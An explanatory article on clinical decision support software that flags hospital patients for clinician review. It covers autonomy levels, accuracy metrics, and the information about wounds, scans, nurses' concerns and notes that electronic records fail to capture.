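# Keeping clinicians in the loop: clinical decision support that flags patients for review

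## What does it mean for software to flag patients instead of deciding for them?

A clinical decision support system is software that uses patient data to inform a clinician's decision. University of Utah Health uses one in Heal at Home, a programme in which hospital patients finish their treatment at home under the care of visiting nurses. A hospital physician typically looks after 10 or 15 patients at a time, but the Heal at Home physicians were reading about 160 charts a day to find candidates, according to Huber, Kawamoto and Papé in *How AI is Helping More Patients Recover at Home*.

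Surgical patients were easier to select than internal medicine patients, because many of them recover predictably and the team could identify them before the operation. For internal medicine, the team first wrote inclusion and exclusion criteria into Epic, the hospital's electronic record system. It then worked with the university's Innovation Lab on a tool that evaluates each patient's vital signs, laboratory values and indicators of stability, along with the exclusion criteria. The tool has to allow for patients whose normal values are unusual, because someone with stable heart failure or cirrhosis has different numbers from someone recovering from a kidney injury. Physicians now start from the tool's shorter list, assess the patients on it, and discuss possible discharge with the teams treating them.

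Huber and colleagues, who helped build the tool and run the programme, don't report how long the shorter list is, how many people on it are unsuitable, or how many suitable people it misses. They do report fewer readmissions and emergency visits than after ordinary home-health discharges, and patient satisfaction near 99%, but these are results of the home-care programme and would be just as good if physicians had found every patient by hand.

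The physicians describe the tool as "less like an autonomous decision-maker" and more like an efficient assistant. Its dashboard marks a patient as "qualified", which reads like a decision, but the mark is a flag because a physician then looks at the patient and may disagree. The mark alone doesn't send anyone home. Flagging a patient for review, in this sense, means bringing the patient to a clinician's attention without making or carrying out the decision.

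### What the software works from and what it produces

An electronic health record contains structured fields, which hold coded or numeric data such as vital signs, laboratory values and prescriptions, and free text, the notes and reports that staff write in ordinary language. The Heal at Home tool appears to work mainly from structured fields. Other systems use both. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* describes two that do so to detect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) early. A clinician may also know things that neither part of the record contains. For example, a physician who has just talked to a patient may have learned that nobody at home can help with the stairs. Information that the clinician has but the system's input data lacks is called side information.

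Decision support is much older than machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs such as MYCIN encoded medical knowledge as rules and returned a diagnosis. According to the National Academy of Medicine, they fell out of use partly because the rules did not carry over to every setting and partly because the programs were separate from the hospital's main information systems, so clinicians had to retype long lists of findings. Most of the systems discussed here are built into the electronic health record, and their output takes several forms.

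The simplest is the rule-based alert, which appears whenever a fixed condition holds. The systematic review *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* includes an American example, a prompt that appeared when a clinician prescribed certain intravenous drugs that also exist in oral form. A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is. Epic's Deterioration Index, for instance, scores inpatients on their risk of getting worse. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that an American hospital group linked the score's alerts directly to the staff who attend emergencies on the wards. A ranked review list orders patients by how likely they are to need a given review, as in the system that Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026) built for *Optimising antibiotic switching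 via forecasting of patient physiology*.

A recommendation goes further and names a course of action. *Effects of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems on decision-making, care delivery*, a review by Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, describes a system that estimated the probability of bacterial infection from blood and microbiology results and advised on antibiotics in the first 72 hours after admission. A drafted order goes further still, because the software fills in the order and the clinician only has to approve it. Epic has a tool that can query a patient's data and fill in sets of orders in advance, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders.

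The same calculation can be used for several of these forms. For example, software can use a risk score to send an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold, or to rank the patients on a ward. The forms differ mainly in how much work they leave for the clinician, which depends more on design than on statistics.

### A scale from information to autonomous management

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale. They classify a task together with the action that follows from it, within a hospital's workflow, so the same software can be at different levels in different hospitals. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action, and whether a person must authorise it for each patient.

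| Level | Name | Clinical example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software condenses a long chart into a summary | A clinician reads it |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software flags an inpatient as a candidate for home care | A physician assesses the patient and decides |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software fills in an order | The order takes effect once a clinician approves it for that patient |
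| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software renews a repeat prescription within set limits | The renewal goes ahead without a clinician's approval of that case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs an imaging service from scan to follow-up and adjusts its course as results arrive | Clinicians step in when something unusual comes up |

Working versions of the lower levels are easy to find. Kawamoto, who was sceptical for a long time, now considers chart summaries quite reliable when a hospital sets them up properly (*Becoming an AI-Forward Health System*, 2026). The clearest case of A3 is in Utah, where the state has let the company Doctronic pilot an AI system that renews prescriptions. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) covers the pilot and the draft law that followed it. A4 is harder to illustrate. *The Path to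 Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) comes nearest, proposing as its top level an agent that checks the quality of a scan, makes the diagnosis, writes the report and schedules the follow-up with minimal human oversight.

One of the two most important steps on the scale is from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. This is where software begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute. They require a clinician's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case before the action goes out. A physician who accepts a flag still has to examine the patient and write the order, and tends to think the case through along the way. If the order is already drafted, the physician can agree with one click but has to do work to disagree, which is a reason for caution. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, wants software to prepare packages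 of low-risk, routine work for clinicians to review, and proposes deliberate friction at the high-risk steps, presumably for this reason.

The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, decisions are delegated, meaning that software may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. A clinician may have approved the protocol months earlier, and another may check a sample of cases afterwards, but the system is still at A3 on Liu and Liu's definition because neither clinician approved the individual patient's prescription.

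Flagging for review belongs at A1, below both boundaries. Some other scales make finer divisions here. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) puts notices, flags and alerts on the bottom rung and recommendation and prioritisation on the next, which would separate a simple flag from a ranked list. That distinction has some merit because a flag concerns one patient, while a ranking also determines which patients get scarce specialist time first.

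Susanto and colleagues use an older three-level scale, whose levels do not correspond exactly to those of the newer one. They sorted 32 studies of machine-learning systems by whether the clinician had to verify the output. In 23, the system was "assistive", meaning that clinicians confirmed or approved its output. Two systems only supplied information, such as a prediction of a dialysis patient's weight without excess fluid. The remaining seven made the decision themselves, even where a clinician then carried it out. One example is screening for diabetic eye disease in which the software's result serves directly as the decision to refer. If a doctor signed each of those referrals without looking at the images, Susanto and colleagues would call the decision autonomous, while Liu and Liu would ask whether the signature counted as informed authorisation.

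This is a weakness in any scale based on permissions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence", which a formally advisory system acquires when it shapes which options clinicians consider, how they rank them, or whom they regard as eligible. A review list necessarily does some of this. At Utah, the physicians decide about the patients on the shorter list but no longer go through all the other charts, so in practice the software has decided, for now, about the patients who are not on the list. In Heal at Home, a missed patient probably spends some extra days in hospital, and their own team can still suggest the programme. Missing a patient with sepsis could be much more harmful.

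Liu and Liu write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and they do not argue that hospitals should move up the scale. They also say that independent evaluation has not yet shown whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. For now, the scale is best used as a vocabulary for describing systems.

### Measuring whether the right patients reach the list

Suppose a hospital has 100 inpatients, 20 of whom could safely go home, and a system flags 25 people.

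| | Could go home | Should stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of suitable patients whom the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Studies often also report specificity, the share of unsuitable patients whom the system does not flag, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. A lower threshold for flagging would catch some of the five missed patients but would usually produce more false flags.

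Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. One system in Susanto and colleagues' review predicted delirium in hospital patients with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 82%. On a ward where one patient in ten develops delirium, those rates would give roughly 7 correct flags and 16 false ones per 100 patients, a precision of about 31%. If half the patients developed it, precision would be 80%. A hospital therefore can't tell from the sensitivity and specificity in a brochure alone how many false flags its staff will have to review.

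For a ranked list, the useful version of precision is precision at k, the share of the top k patients who truly meet the criterion. If a physician has time to review ten charts and eight of the top ten patients could go home, precision at 10 is 80%. Patients further down the list do not affect it.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the order of the whole list. It is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable patient ranks above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. The 20 suitable and 80 unsuitable patients in the table make 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable patient. If the suitable patient ranks higher in 1,400 of them, the AUROC is 1,400 ÷ 1,600 = 0.875. Random order gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1. Every pair counts equally, including pairs near the bottom that no physician will reach, so two systems with the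 same AUROC can differ a good deal in their top ten names. Ross and colleagues report both measures but regard precision among the top five as closest to how a hospital would use their system.

None of the measures so far depends on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. If a system is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance will turn out to be suitable. Halving every probability in such a system leaves the order of the list and the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration, and a rule that flags everyone above 50% will then flag nobody, because no halved probability can exceed 50%. A common summary measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum if the patient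 is suitable and 0.49 if not, so lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and how well the system distinguishes suitable patients from unsuitable ones.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which patients "could go home". In practice, researchers have to choose a criterion they can check, and it may be narrower than the clinical question. Ross and colleagues test their system on whether a patient's vital signs stay within normal ranges, which they describe as only one part of the decision to change antibiotics. A system can score very well against such a criterion and still flag patients whose care a physician has good reason not to change.

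### The principle and the two reasons for it

Software that flags patients is meant to bring the right ones to a clinician's attention and leave the decision to the clinician. Ross and colleagues write that their goal is "not to automate" the change of antibiotics but to surface patients for expert review. The National Academy of Medicine similarly holds that diagnostic tools should augment a clinician's expertise and not dictate care.

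People give two reasons, often together, for having software flag patients and leaving the decision to clinicians. The first is that clinicians have information the software lacks. Ross and colleagues give this reason when they point out that the antibiotic decision depends partly on things the structured record captures poorly, such as bedside assessments. The second is that a person should answer for the decision. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* gives this reason when it assigns human supervision the role of preserving accountability.

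The arguments from side information and from answerability can fail separately, and they support different arrangements. The argument from side information is a factual claim that clinicians know relevant things the system does not. It weakens as software gets better at using notes and images, and it has little force in cases where the clinician knows nothing extra. It also depends on clinicians making good use of what they know, which they may not do. The argument from answerability would hold even if the system had perfect information, but it needs a reviewer with enough time and knowledge to disagree. Otherwise the reviewer's signature does little more than supply someone to blame. It is also open to the reply that a company or hospital could answer for a delegated decision instead. Later sections test both arguments, along with the opposing view in *The case for delegated AI autonomy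 for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025).

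## Why are wounds, images and bedside findings hard to capture in the structured record?

A nurse changing the dressing on a leg ulcer, an open wound that is slow to heal, sees how big the wound is and whether its base is red and healthy or covered in dead tissue. She notices the smell and how much fluid has soaked into the old dressing. If she has treated the patient before, she can usually tell whether the wound looks better than it did last week. The patient may mention that he has stopped wearing his compression stocking because he can't pull it on alone. Afterwards, the structured record may hold little more than the wound's length and width and a code for the type of ulcer.

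The rest can go missing in several ways, and the remedy depends on which of them is to blame.

| What goes wrong | In the case of the ulcer | What might recover the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes it down | The nurse hears about the stocking but doesn't note it | Asking the nurse or the patient |
| It exists only as text or a picture | She describes the dead tissue in a note, or takes a photograph | Software that reads notes or images |
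| It arrives late, or someone copies it forward | She enters the measurements at the end of her shift, or a colleague pastes last week's description into today's note | Checking time stamps and comparing entries |
| A coded field flattens it | The only choices for fluid are "light", "moderate" and "heavy" | A more detailed field, or the original note |
| Nobody measures it | Nobody checks the blood supply to the leg | Doing the test |

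Copying forward is probably the hardest to notice, because the entry looks complete. A blank field at least shows that something is missing.

Codes can also mislead because staff enter them for purposes other than describing the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that a diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, when the patient may already have had the disease for years. The billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the reason the patient came. They also cite research in which new diagnoses related to depression rose sharply once medical practices had a financial reason to screen for it, though presumably the number of people with depression had not changed to match.

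### Missing tests and the timing of tests

Clinicians mostly order tests because they suspect something, so a missing result is weak evidence that nobody was worried, and a result at an odd hour is evidence that somebody was. To measure how informative such evidence is, Agniel and colleagues took 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year 2005–06 and checked whether the hospitals' records showed them as alive three years after that year ended.

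They first looked only at whether a patient had had a given test, not at the result, and adjusted for age, sex and race. This helped to predict survival for 233 of 272 common laboratory tests. Patients who had had the test were more likely to die in 211 of those cases and less likely to die in the other 22, which included tests that doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

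The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind, and it was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests. One example is the white blood cell count, which doctors often use to look for infection. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour predicts survival better than the count does. The gap between tests showed a similar pattern. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous one, 78.9% survived, compared with 97.4% of those with an abnormally low count after a gap of at least a year.

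Part of the effect of the hour arises because hospital inpatients have more early-morning tests than outpatients do. Some of the association remained when Agniel and colleagues adjusted for the setting. But they examined one test at a time, and timing would probably add less to software that can also use a patient's diagnoses, drugs and other results to identify who is sick. The data are also twenty years old and come from one city.

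*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found the same general pattern in the records of 10,000 patients who had had an anaesthetic. Patients whom the anaesthetist rated as class 4 (severe disease) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated as class 1 (healthy), and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore end up with a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

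Developers can use the pattern of what doctors measured, which may carry clinical context. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, one model fills in the gaps among 39 laboratory measurements before a second makes predictions, and the pattern remains partly available to the second model. Replacing every blank with an average value would discard that context.

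However, the output of software that relies on the timing of tests partly reflects what clinicians already suspect, so its predictions may be less independent than they look. The software can also fail when testing habits change. If a hospital began taking blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the patients would be no sicker than before, but a test at that hour would be a much weaker sign of illness.

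### Wounds

Specialist wound clinics try hard to fill in structured fields, so their records are an unusually good test of what those fields can and can't capture. In *Development of a Model to Predict Healing of Chronic Wounds*, Cho, Mattke and colleagues (2020) used first-visit records for 620,356 wounds from 532 American clinics to predict which would heal within 12 weeks. About 59% did. With only demographic details such as age, sex and smoking, their model had an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than chance (0.5). Adding the patient's other illnesses and number of wounds raised it to 0.605. Adding fields that described the wound itself, such as location, area, depth and type, raised it to 0.712, a slightly larger gain than all the other fields together had made over chance.

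They were also incomplete. Smoking status was unknown for 31% of the wounds and body mass index was missing for 54%. Cho and colleagues discarded about 20,000 wounds because the dimensions were implausible or the patient's age or sex was missing. They knew from earlier research that nutrition, antibiotic treatment, long-term blood sugar and the ankle-brachial index (blood pressure at the ankle divided by that in the arm, a check on the leg's blood supply) help predict healing. The clinics usually collected this information at the first visit, but the researchers couldn't use it because staff typed it in as free text.

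Even a missing measurement can be informative. Clinicians recorded the depth of 18% of the wounds as "unknown". Only 49% of these healed in time, compared with 54% of the wounds they classed as full-thickness, the deepest category. This is probably because depth is hardest to judge when dead tissue covers the base of the wound, which is itself a bad sign.

#### Area

Clinicians usually measure a wound by holding a paper ruler against it and multiplying the longest length by the width. This treats the wound as a rectangle. For an elliptical wound of 6 cm by 4 cm, the ruler method gives 24 cm², which is 27% more than the true area of about 18.8 cm² (π/4 × length × width), even if the nurse reads the ruler perfectly. The error can be larger for a more irregular wound.

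The error is much larger in practice. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Digital Area and Depth Measurements of Surface Wounds* (Linden, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared ruler measurements of 33 wounds with outlines that three experts traced on high-resolution photographs. The ruler measurements were off by 78% on average (95% confidence interval 41% to 115%). A handheld imaging device, the MolecuLightDX, was off by 6.6% when its software found the edge of the wound and by 7.6% when a clinician traced the edge on its screen.

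Three of the six authors work for the device's manufacturer, but the choice of wounds is a bigger reason for caution. Linden and colleagues excluded wounds that extend under the skin at the edges or tunnel into deeper tissue, wounds that wrap around a limb, and wounds in awkward places such as the groin, deep skin folds and strongly curved parts of the buttocks. Many serious pressure ulcers fall into one of these groups. A clinic could also correct part of the ruler's error without any device by multiplying the ruler-based area by π/4, as Cho and colleagues did.

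Dege, Borst and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Based Wound Measurement in a Telemedicine‐Style Workflow*, tested a setup closer to remote care, in which five physicians estimated the length and width of wounds from photographs and two AI models did the same by outlining the wound. Two experienced raters had already measured each wound in person. The better model was off by an average of 0.82 cm in length and 0.69 cm in width, and the average of the five physicians' estimates was off by 0.82 cm and 0.65 cm. Individual physicians varied a good deal, so a clinic that relies on one doctor's estimate might well gain from the software, though the study had only 20 photographs.

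Both models underestimated the width of wounds, and most of the tissue they missed was in the larger wounds. This could distort measurements taken over time. If software underestimates a wound when it is large but measures it correctly once it is small, the wound will seem to have shrunk less than it has.

An average score can also hide failures. Researchers often score an AI outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Burn and Wound Care*, a review, gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for recent wound models. The second model that Dege and colleagues tested averaged a respectable 0.82, but it scored only 0.17 and 0.38 on two of the 20 photographs because it missed most of the wound. A nurse looking at the outline on a screen would spot this at once, but software that received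 only the resulting number would have no way to detect it.

#### Depth, tissue and fluid

Wound depth is harder to measure. A nurse can push a cotton swab into the wound and hold it against a ruler, but this is imprecise and can hurt, and many nurses don't do it. Lindborg, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate AI-Based Characterization of Wound Size and Tissue Composition*, write that depth measurements in health records are unreliable or absent. They tested SeeWound 2, an app that measures distance with a tablet's laser sensor. The app reconstructs where the skin surface would have been and calculates how far below it the wound goes.

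Reported accuracy was about 96% for wound area and 91% for depth. It was 80% for the share of the wound covered by slough (soft, usually yellowish dead tissue) and 85% for the share covered by necrosis (dead tissue, often dark). The area and depth tests each involved about ten patients, and the tissue test involved 25. One author is from the manufacturer. The sensor resolves depth only to within 3 mm, so it can't distinguish the depths of shallow wounds.

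The tissue figures are less disappointing than they seem, because the physicians' own tracings were not very consistent. Repeated tracings of slough had a precision of about 89%, and software can't be expected to match them much more closely than that. The app did better at the simpler task of detecting whether slough was present, which it got right for 89% of the wounds in a larger group of 466 patients.

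Photographs capture little about a wound's smell or the fluid it leaks, called exudate. The amount of exudate is easiest to judge from the old dressing, but the nurse has usually thrown that away and cleaned the wound before anyone takes a photograph. For these details, the record still depends on what the nurse enters.

#### Trend

Clinicians care less about the size of a wound on one day than about whether it is shrinking. The standard measure is percentage area reduction:

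(initial area − current area) ÷ initial area × 100

A wound that goes from 12 cm² to 9 cm² has shrunk by 25%. *Predicting wound healing outcomes* (Goldstone, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians and researchers often regard a wound as chronic or non-healing if it has shrunk by less than 20–30% after four weeks of care. Linden and colleagues cite evidence that a reduction of at least 40% by then is a reliable sign that the wound will eventually heal.

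A constant error doesn't affect the percentage change in wound area. If a nurse overestimates the area by 27% every time, the excess cancels out. Inconsistent errors can make an unchanged wound appear to shrink or grow. Suppose a wound stays at 10 cm², but one nurse overestimates it by 15% and records 11.5 cm², and four weeks later a colleague underestimates it by 15% and records 8.5 cm². The record would show a 26% reduction.

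The measure can also be misleading even when every reading is correct. Wounds generally heal from the base upward, so a deep wound may be filling in well while its area stays the same. Poor circulation and nerve damage often slow healing in diabetic foot ulcers, so a threshold that suits a simple injury may not suit them.

Goldstone and colleagues tested percentage area reduction on records of 173,816 wounds, mostly from nursing homes. At four weeks, it predicted which wounds would take more than 12 weeks to heal with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak for a measure that, they say, the US Food and Drug Administration considers the best available stand-in for healing in trials of wound products.

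The researchers compared area reduction with an AI-based index that combines area with tissue type, fluid, the condition of the wound's edges, its location and the care setting. For pressure ulcers, the index reached 66% at three weeks, compared with 60% for area reduction, and 70% at four weeks. Most of the researchers work or have worked for Swift Medical, which makes the tool. They calculated the index from past records, so nobody has yet shown that the extra week changes what happens to patients. The gain is about five percentage points, so a clinician who knows the patient can still add a lot. Several inputs, including the type and amount of fluid, still come from a nurse who looked at the wound and filled in a field.

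#### Standard fields

Hospitals could ask everyone to record wounds the same way, and several scales exist for this. The Pressure Ulcer Scale for Healing, for example, scores size, fluid and tissue type. Goldstone and colleagues note that it still relies on subjective assessment and consistent training, and that there is no clear evidence of wide use. Time is presumably one obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Diagnostic and Decision-Making Assistance in Chronic Wounds*, a systematic review, includes a study in which an AI tool cut the average assessment to 62 seconds. Lindborg and colleagues' app can also send its measurements to a major Swedish record system, so the nurse doesn't have to type them in.

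Such tools could improve the structured record more than a better prediction model would, because they fill fields that are now empty. But standard fields lose detail. A wound that is drying out and one that started to leak yesterday can both be recorded as having "moderate" fluid.

### Scans and their reports

A scan's images are stored in a separate archive, the radiologist's report is free text, and the structured fields often hold only the type of scan, the date and a billing code. Software that works from those fields can therefore detect that a patient had a chest scan on Tuesday, but not what the scan showed.

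Even the radiology report omits most of what the image shows, because radiologists write to answer the referring doctor's question. "No sign of pneumonia" may be a good answer and still leave out how thin the patient's muscles have become, which would interest a physician deciding whether the patient can manage at home.

Comparing a scan with earlier ones gives further information that no single image contains. Suppose a scan shows a lump in the lung 8 mm across. If it was also 8 mm across a year ago, that is reassuring. If it was 6 mm, its volume has grown by a factor of (8 ÷ 6)³, or about 2.4, and the patient probably needs further tests soon. Someone has to compare the two images, and the earlier one may be at a different hospital. Comparing each scan only with the one just before it can miss a slow change, because the difference may look small each time.

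Image-reading models can supply some of what the fields lack. Some sort images into categories, as in the screening for diabetic eye disease that Susanto and colleagues describe. Others outline and measure a feature in the image. The review of burn and wound care describes a system that outlines burns and calculates the percentage of body surface they cover, with results comparable to experienced clinicians'. Doctors use that percentage to decide how much fluid to give, and it fits in a numeric field.

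Such measurements are the most useful addition to a system that ranks or flags patients, because software can repeat them on every scan to show a trend. A model still needs the earlier images to report growth, and the referral to allow for the reason behind the scan. Developers can supply both, so this gap should narrow faster than the ones at the bedside.

### Appearance, frailty and worry

Experienced staff often judge how ill a patient is from the doorway, by skin colour, posture, the effort of breathing, and whether the patient answers questions as he did yesterday. According to *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, emergency department staff quickly combine vital signs with the patient's symptoms, visible distress and overall appearance.

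Early warning scores, which hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse, leave out most of this information. The British National Early Warning Score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and a total of 5 or more normally triggers an urgent review. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient with a heart attack who scores below 5 but has other signs and symptoms that need emergency care.

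Frailty, a reduced ability to recover from illness or injury, is another example, though it changes more slowly. A physiotherapist sees it in how a patient gets out of a chair. Staff can record it as a single number on a scale, which is much better than nothing, but two patients with the same number may need quite different help, for example if one is unsteady and the other is forgetful. The number also goes out of date, because a patient who was fit on admission may no longer be fit after two weeks in bed.

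#### What nurses' worry consists of

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than other clinicians do, and they often sense trouble before the vital signs change. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 articles and concluded that this worry draws on knowing the patient, along with physical assessment, past experience and pattern recognition. A nurse who has looked after someone for three days can compare him with his own baseline rather than with people in general, as a score does.

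Many hospitals already let nurses call the emergency team because they are worried, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. At one hospital that Byrne and colleagues cite, worry or concern accounted for nearly 25% of calls to the team. Nurses are probably worried in a larger share of cases, because they don't always speak up. Some fear how colleagues will react, and in one study many nurses didn't call even though they were worried and knew the patient met the formal criteria.

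One response is to record nurses' worry in structured fields. The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score lists nine indicators, including changes in breathing and circulation, shivering, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's own feeling of getting worse, and the nurse's subjective observations. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that a checklist of this kind helped to identify patients with complications on surgical wards where patients wore sensors. Nurses often said they were worried because the patient reported feeling worse. Sensors don't record that, so the researchers suggest building such scores into the electronic record. The drawback is that busy nurses would have another form to complete.

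#### Inferring worry from how nurses document

Nurses also record their concerns in places where few people look. On paper, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured note to the front of the chart. In electronic records, the nurse may add a comment beside a vital sign, but other staff rarely view these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

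CONCERN, an early warning system that a team led from Columbia University developed, takes advantage of the fact that worried nurses act differently. They check vital signs more often than the routine requires, and they write more comments. They may hold back a drug that is due, or give one that the doctor prescribed for use only when needed. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe how the software turns these actions into a score:

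1. It counts such actions over the past 12 hours, notes when they took place, and also analyses the content of nurses' notes.
2. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each input a weight, combines them into one estimate of risk. The team chose it partly because clinicians wanted to be able to see what lay behind a score.
3. The hospital's patient list shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon. The team set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow.
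4. A clinician who double-clicks on the icon sees which factors contributed and how the score has changed over 72 hours.

The team considers yellow arguably the most important colour because it marks patients whose risk has risen but who are not yet getting worse. On past records, an earlier version of the system predicted deterioration about as well as the Modified Early Warning Score, a common score based on vital signs, but 42 hours sooner.

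The team then ran a year-long trial covering 74 hospital units in two American health systems and about 60,000 admissions. They randomised units rather than individual patients, because the same nurses and doctors look after many patients and would otherwise have had scores for only some of them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on the units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, stays were also more than half a day shorter on average and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. The published reduction in the risk of death is 35.6%, smaller than the 42% calculated from the raw rates, presumably because the analysis adjusted for differences between units and patients.

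These are striking results for a coloured icon on a list, and it would be very valuable for people who did not build the system to repeat the trial. The protocol listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the harms that the system should reduce, but patients on the CONCERN units were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The obvious explanation, that doctors saved lives by moving patients earlier, is plausible but was formed after the fact.

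The trial tested a package that included training and a carefully designed display, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the information about nurses' behaviour. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) looked at that information separately in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. They used records of 63,285 intensive care admissions from a database covering 208 American hospitals and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead.

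| Data used | Sensitivity | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score only | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Frequency of documentation only | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so it is high only if both are high. Counting how often staff recorded observations worked slightly better than the vital-sign score, and combining the two worked better than either alone. This is fairly good evidence that nurses' behaviour contains information that the vital signs lack. But even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who later deteriorated, and about three in four of its warnings were false. Intensive care nurses record observations very frequently for every patient, so the signal may be stronger on ordinary wards, where CONCERN counts more kinds of action.

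CONCERN indicates that a nurse is probably worried but gives much less information about why, so a doctor who sees a yellow icon still has to ask the nurse. The method also depends on nurses having time to document. If a nurse with too many patients skips the extra checks, her patients may look safer than they are. This would happen on the shifts when a warning would be most useful.

### Notes, plans and preferences

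Much of what decides when a patient can go home is conditional or temporary. For example, a daughter can stay until Friday, the patient would accept tablets but refuses to come back for injections, or the team plans to stop an antibiotic if tomorrow's laboratory culture shows no bacteria. Clinicians write many of these details in notes because a field such as "lives alone: yes/no" has no room for them.

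Language models are now good at extracting facts from such notes. *Artificial Intelligence for Surgical Data Management and Decision Support* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas Chacón and Cordero-Bermúdez, 2025) describes a study by Friedman and colleagues in which a language model extracted wound details from patients' charts. The time per chart fell from 7.56 minutes to 1.03, and 95.7% of the details were correct. The paper also cites a system that extracted 48 items from breast cancer reports, with an F-measure above 0.90 for most of them. The ankle-brachial index and other free-text details that Cho and colleagues had to leave out in 2020 would be good candidates for this kind of extraction today.

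If a decision depends on ten details, each with 95.7% accuracy and independent errors, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.957¹⁰, or about 64%. Accuracy also varied between details, from 98.6% for the easiest to 74.7% for the hardest, so a hospital would need to know which ones it was relying on. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues add that models sometimes put facts in the wrong category or invent them, and that most studies come from single hospitals and use past records. Language models have improved quickly, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

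Needs after discharge are likely to be harder to extract than wound details. A wound has one size on a given day, and a reader can check the answer against the note. A patient's ability to manage stairs may come up in a physiotherapist's note, a social worker's phone call and a doctor's plan, and these may disagree because the situation changed. A model has to identify the latest statement and determine whether "will need a walking frame" means that somebody has ordered one.

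Better models won't fix errors in the notes themselves. If a doctor has pasted last week's wound description into today's note, a model that extracts it perfectly will produce a wrong value with today's date on it. This may be worse than a blank, because once the value is in a structured field, nobody can see that it came from an old paragraph. Linking each extracted value to its source sentence would at least let a clinician check.

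### What nobody recorded

Even software that read every note, photograph and scan without error would miss information that was never recorded. Some of that information is known only to staff or family. A nurse may know about the patient's compression stocking, a physician may remember that he looked grey on the morning round, and his wife may know that he has been hiding his pain because he wants to go home. A system can get this information only by prompting someone to share it, and clinicians may still not make good decisions with it.

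In other cases nobody has the information. Agniel and colleagues note that a raised white cell count stays unknown unless a doctor orders the test. The same is true of the state of a wound that nobody has unwrapped since Monday, or a preference that nobody has asked about. Here the clinician has no more information than the software, but can go to the bedside, take off the dressing and ask. A review can supply the missing information only if it includes that visit, because a physician who just reads the same record on a screen will find the same gaps.

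## Does what clinicians see outside the record improve their decisions?

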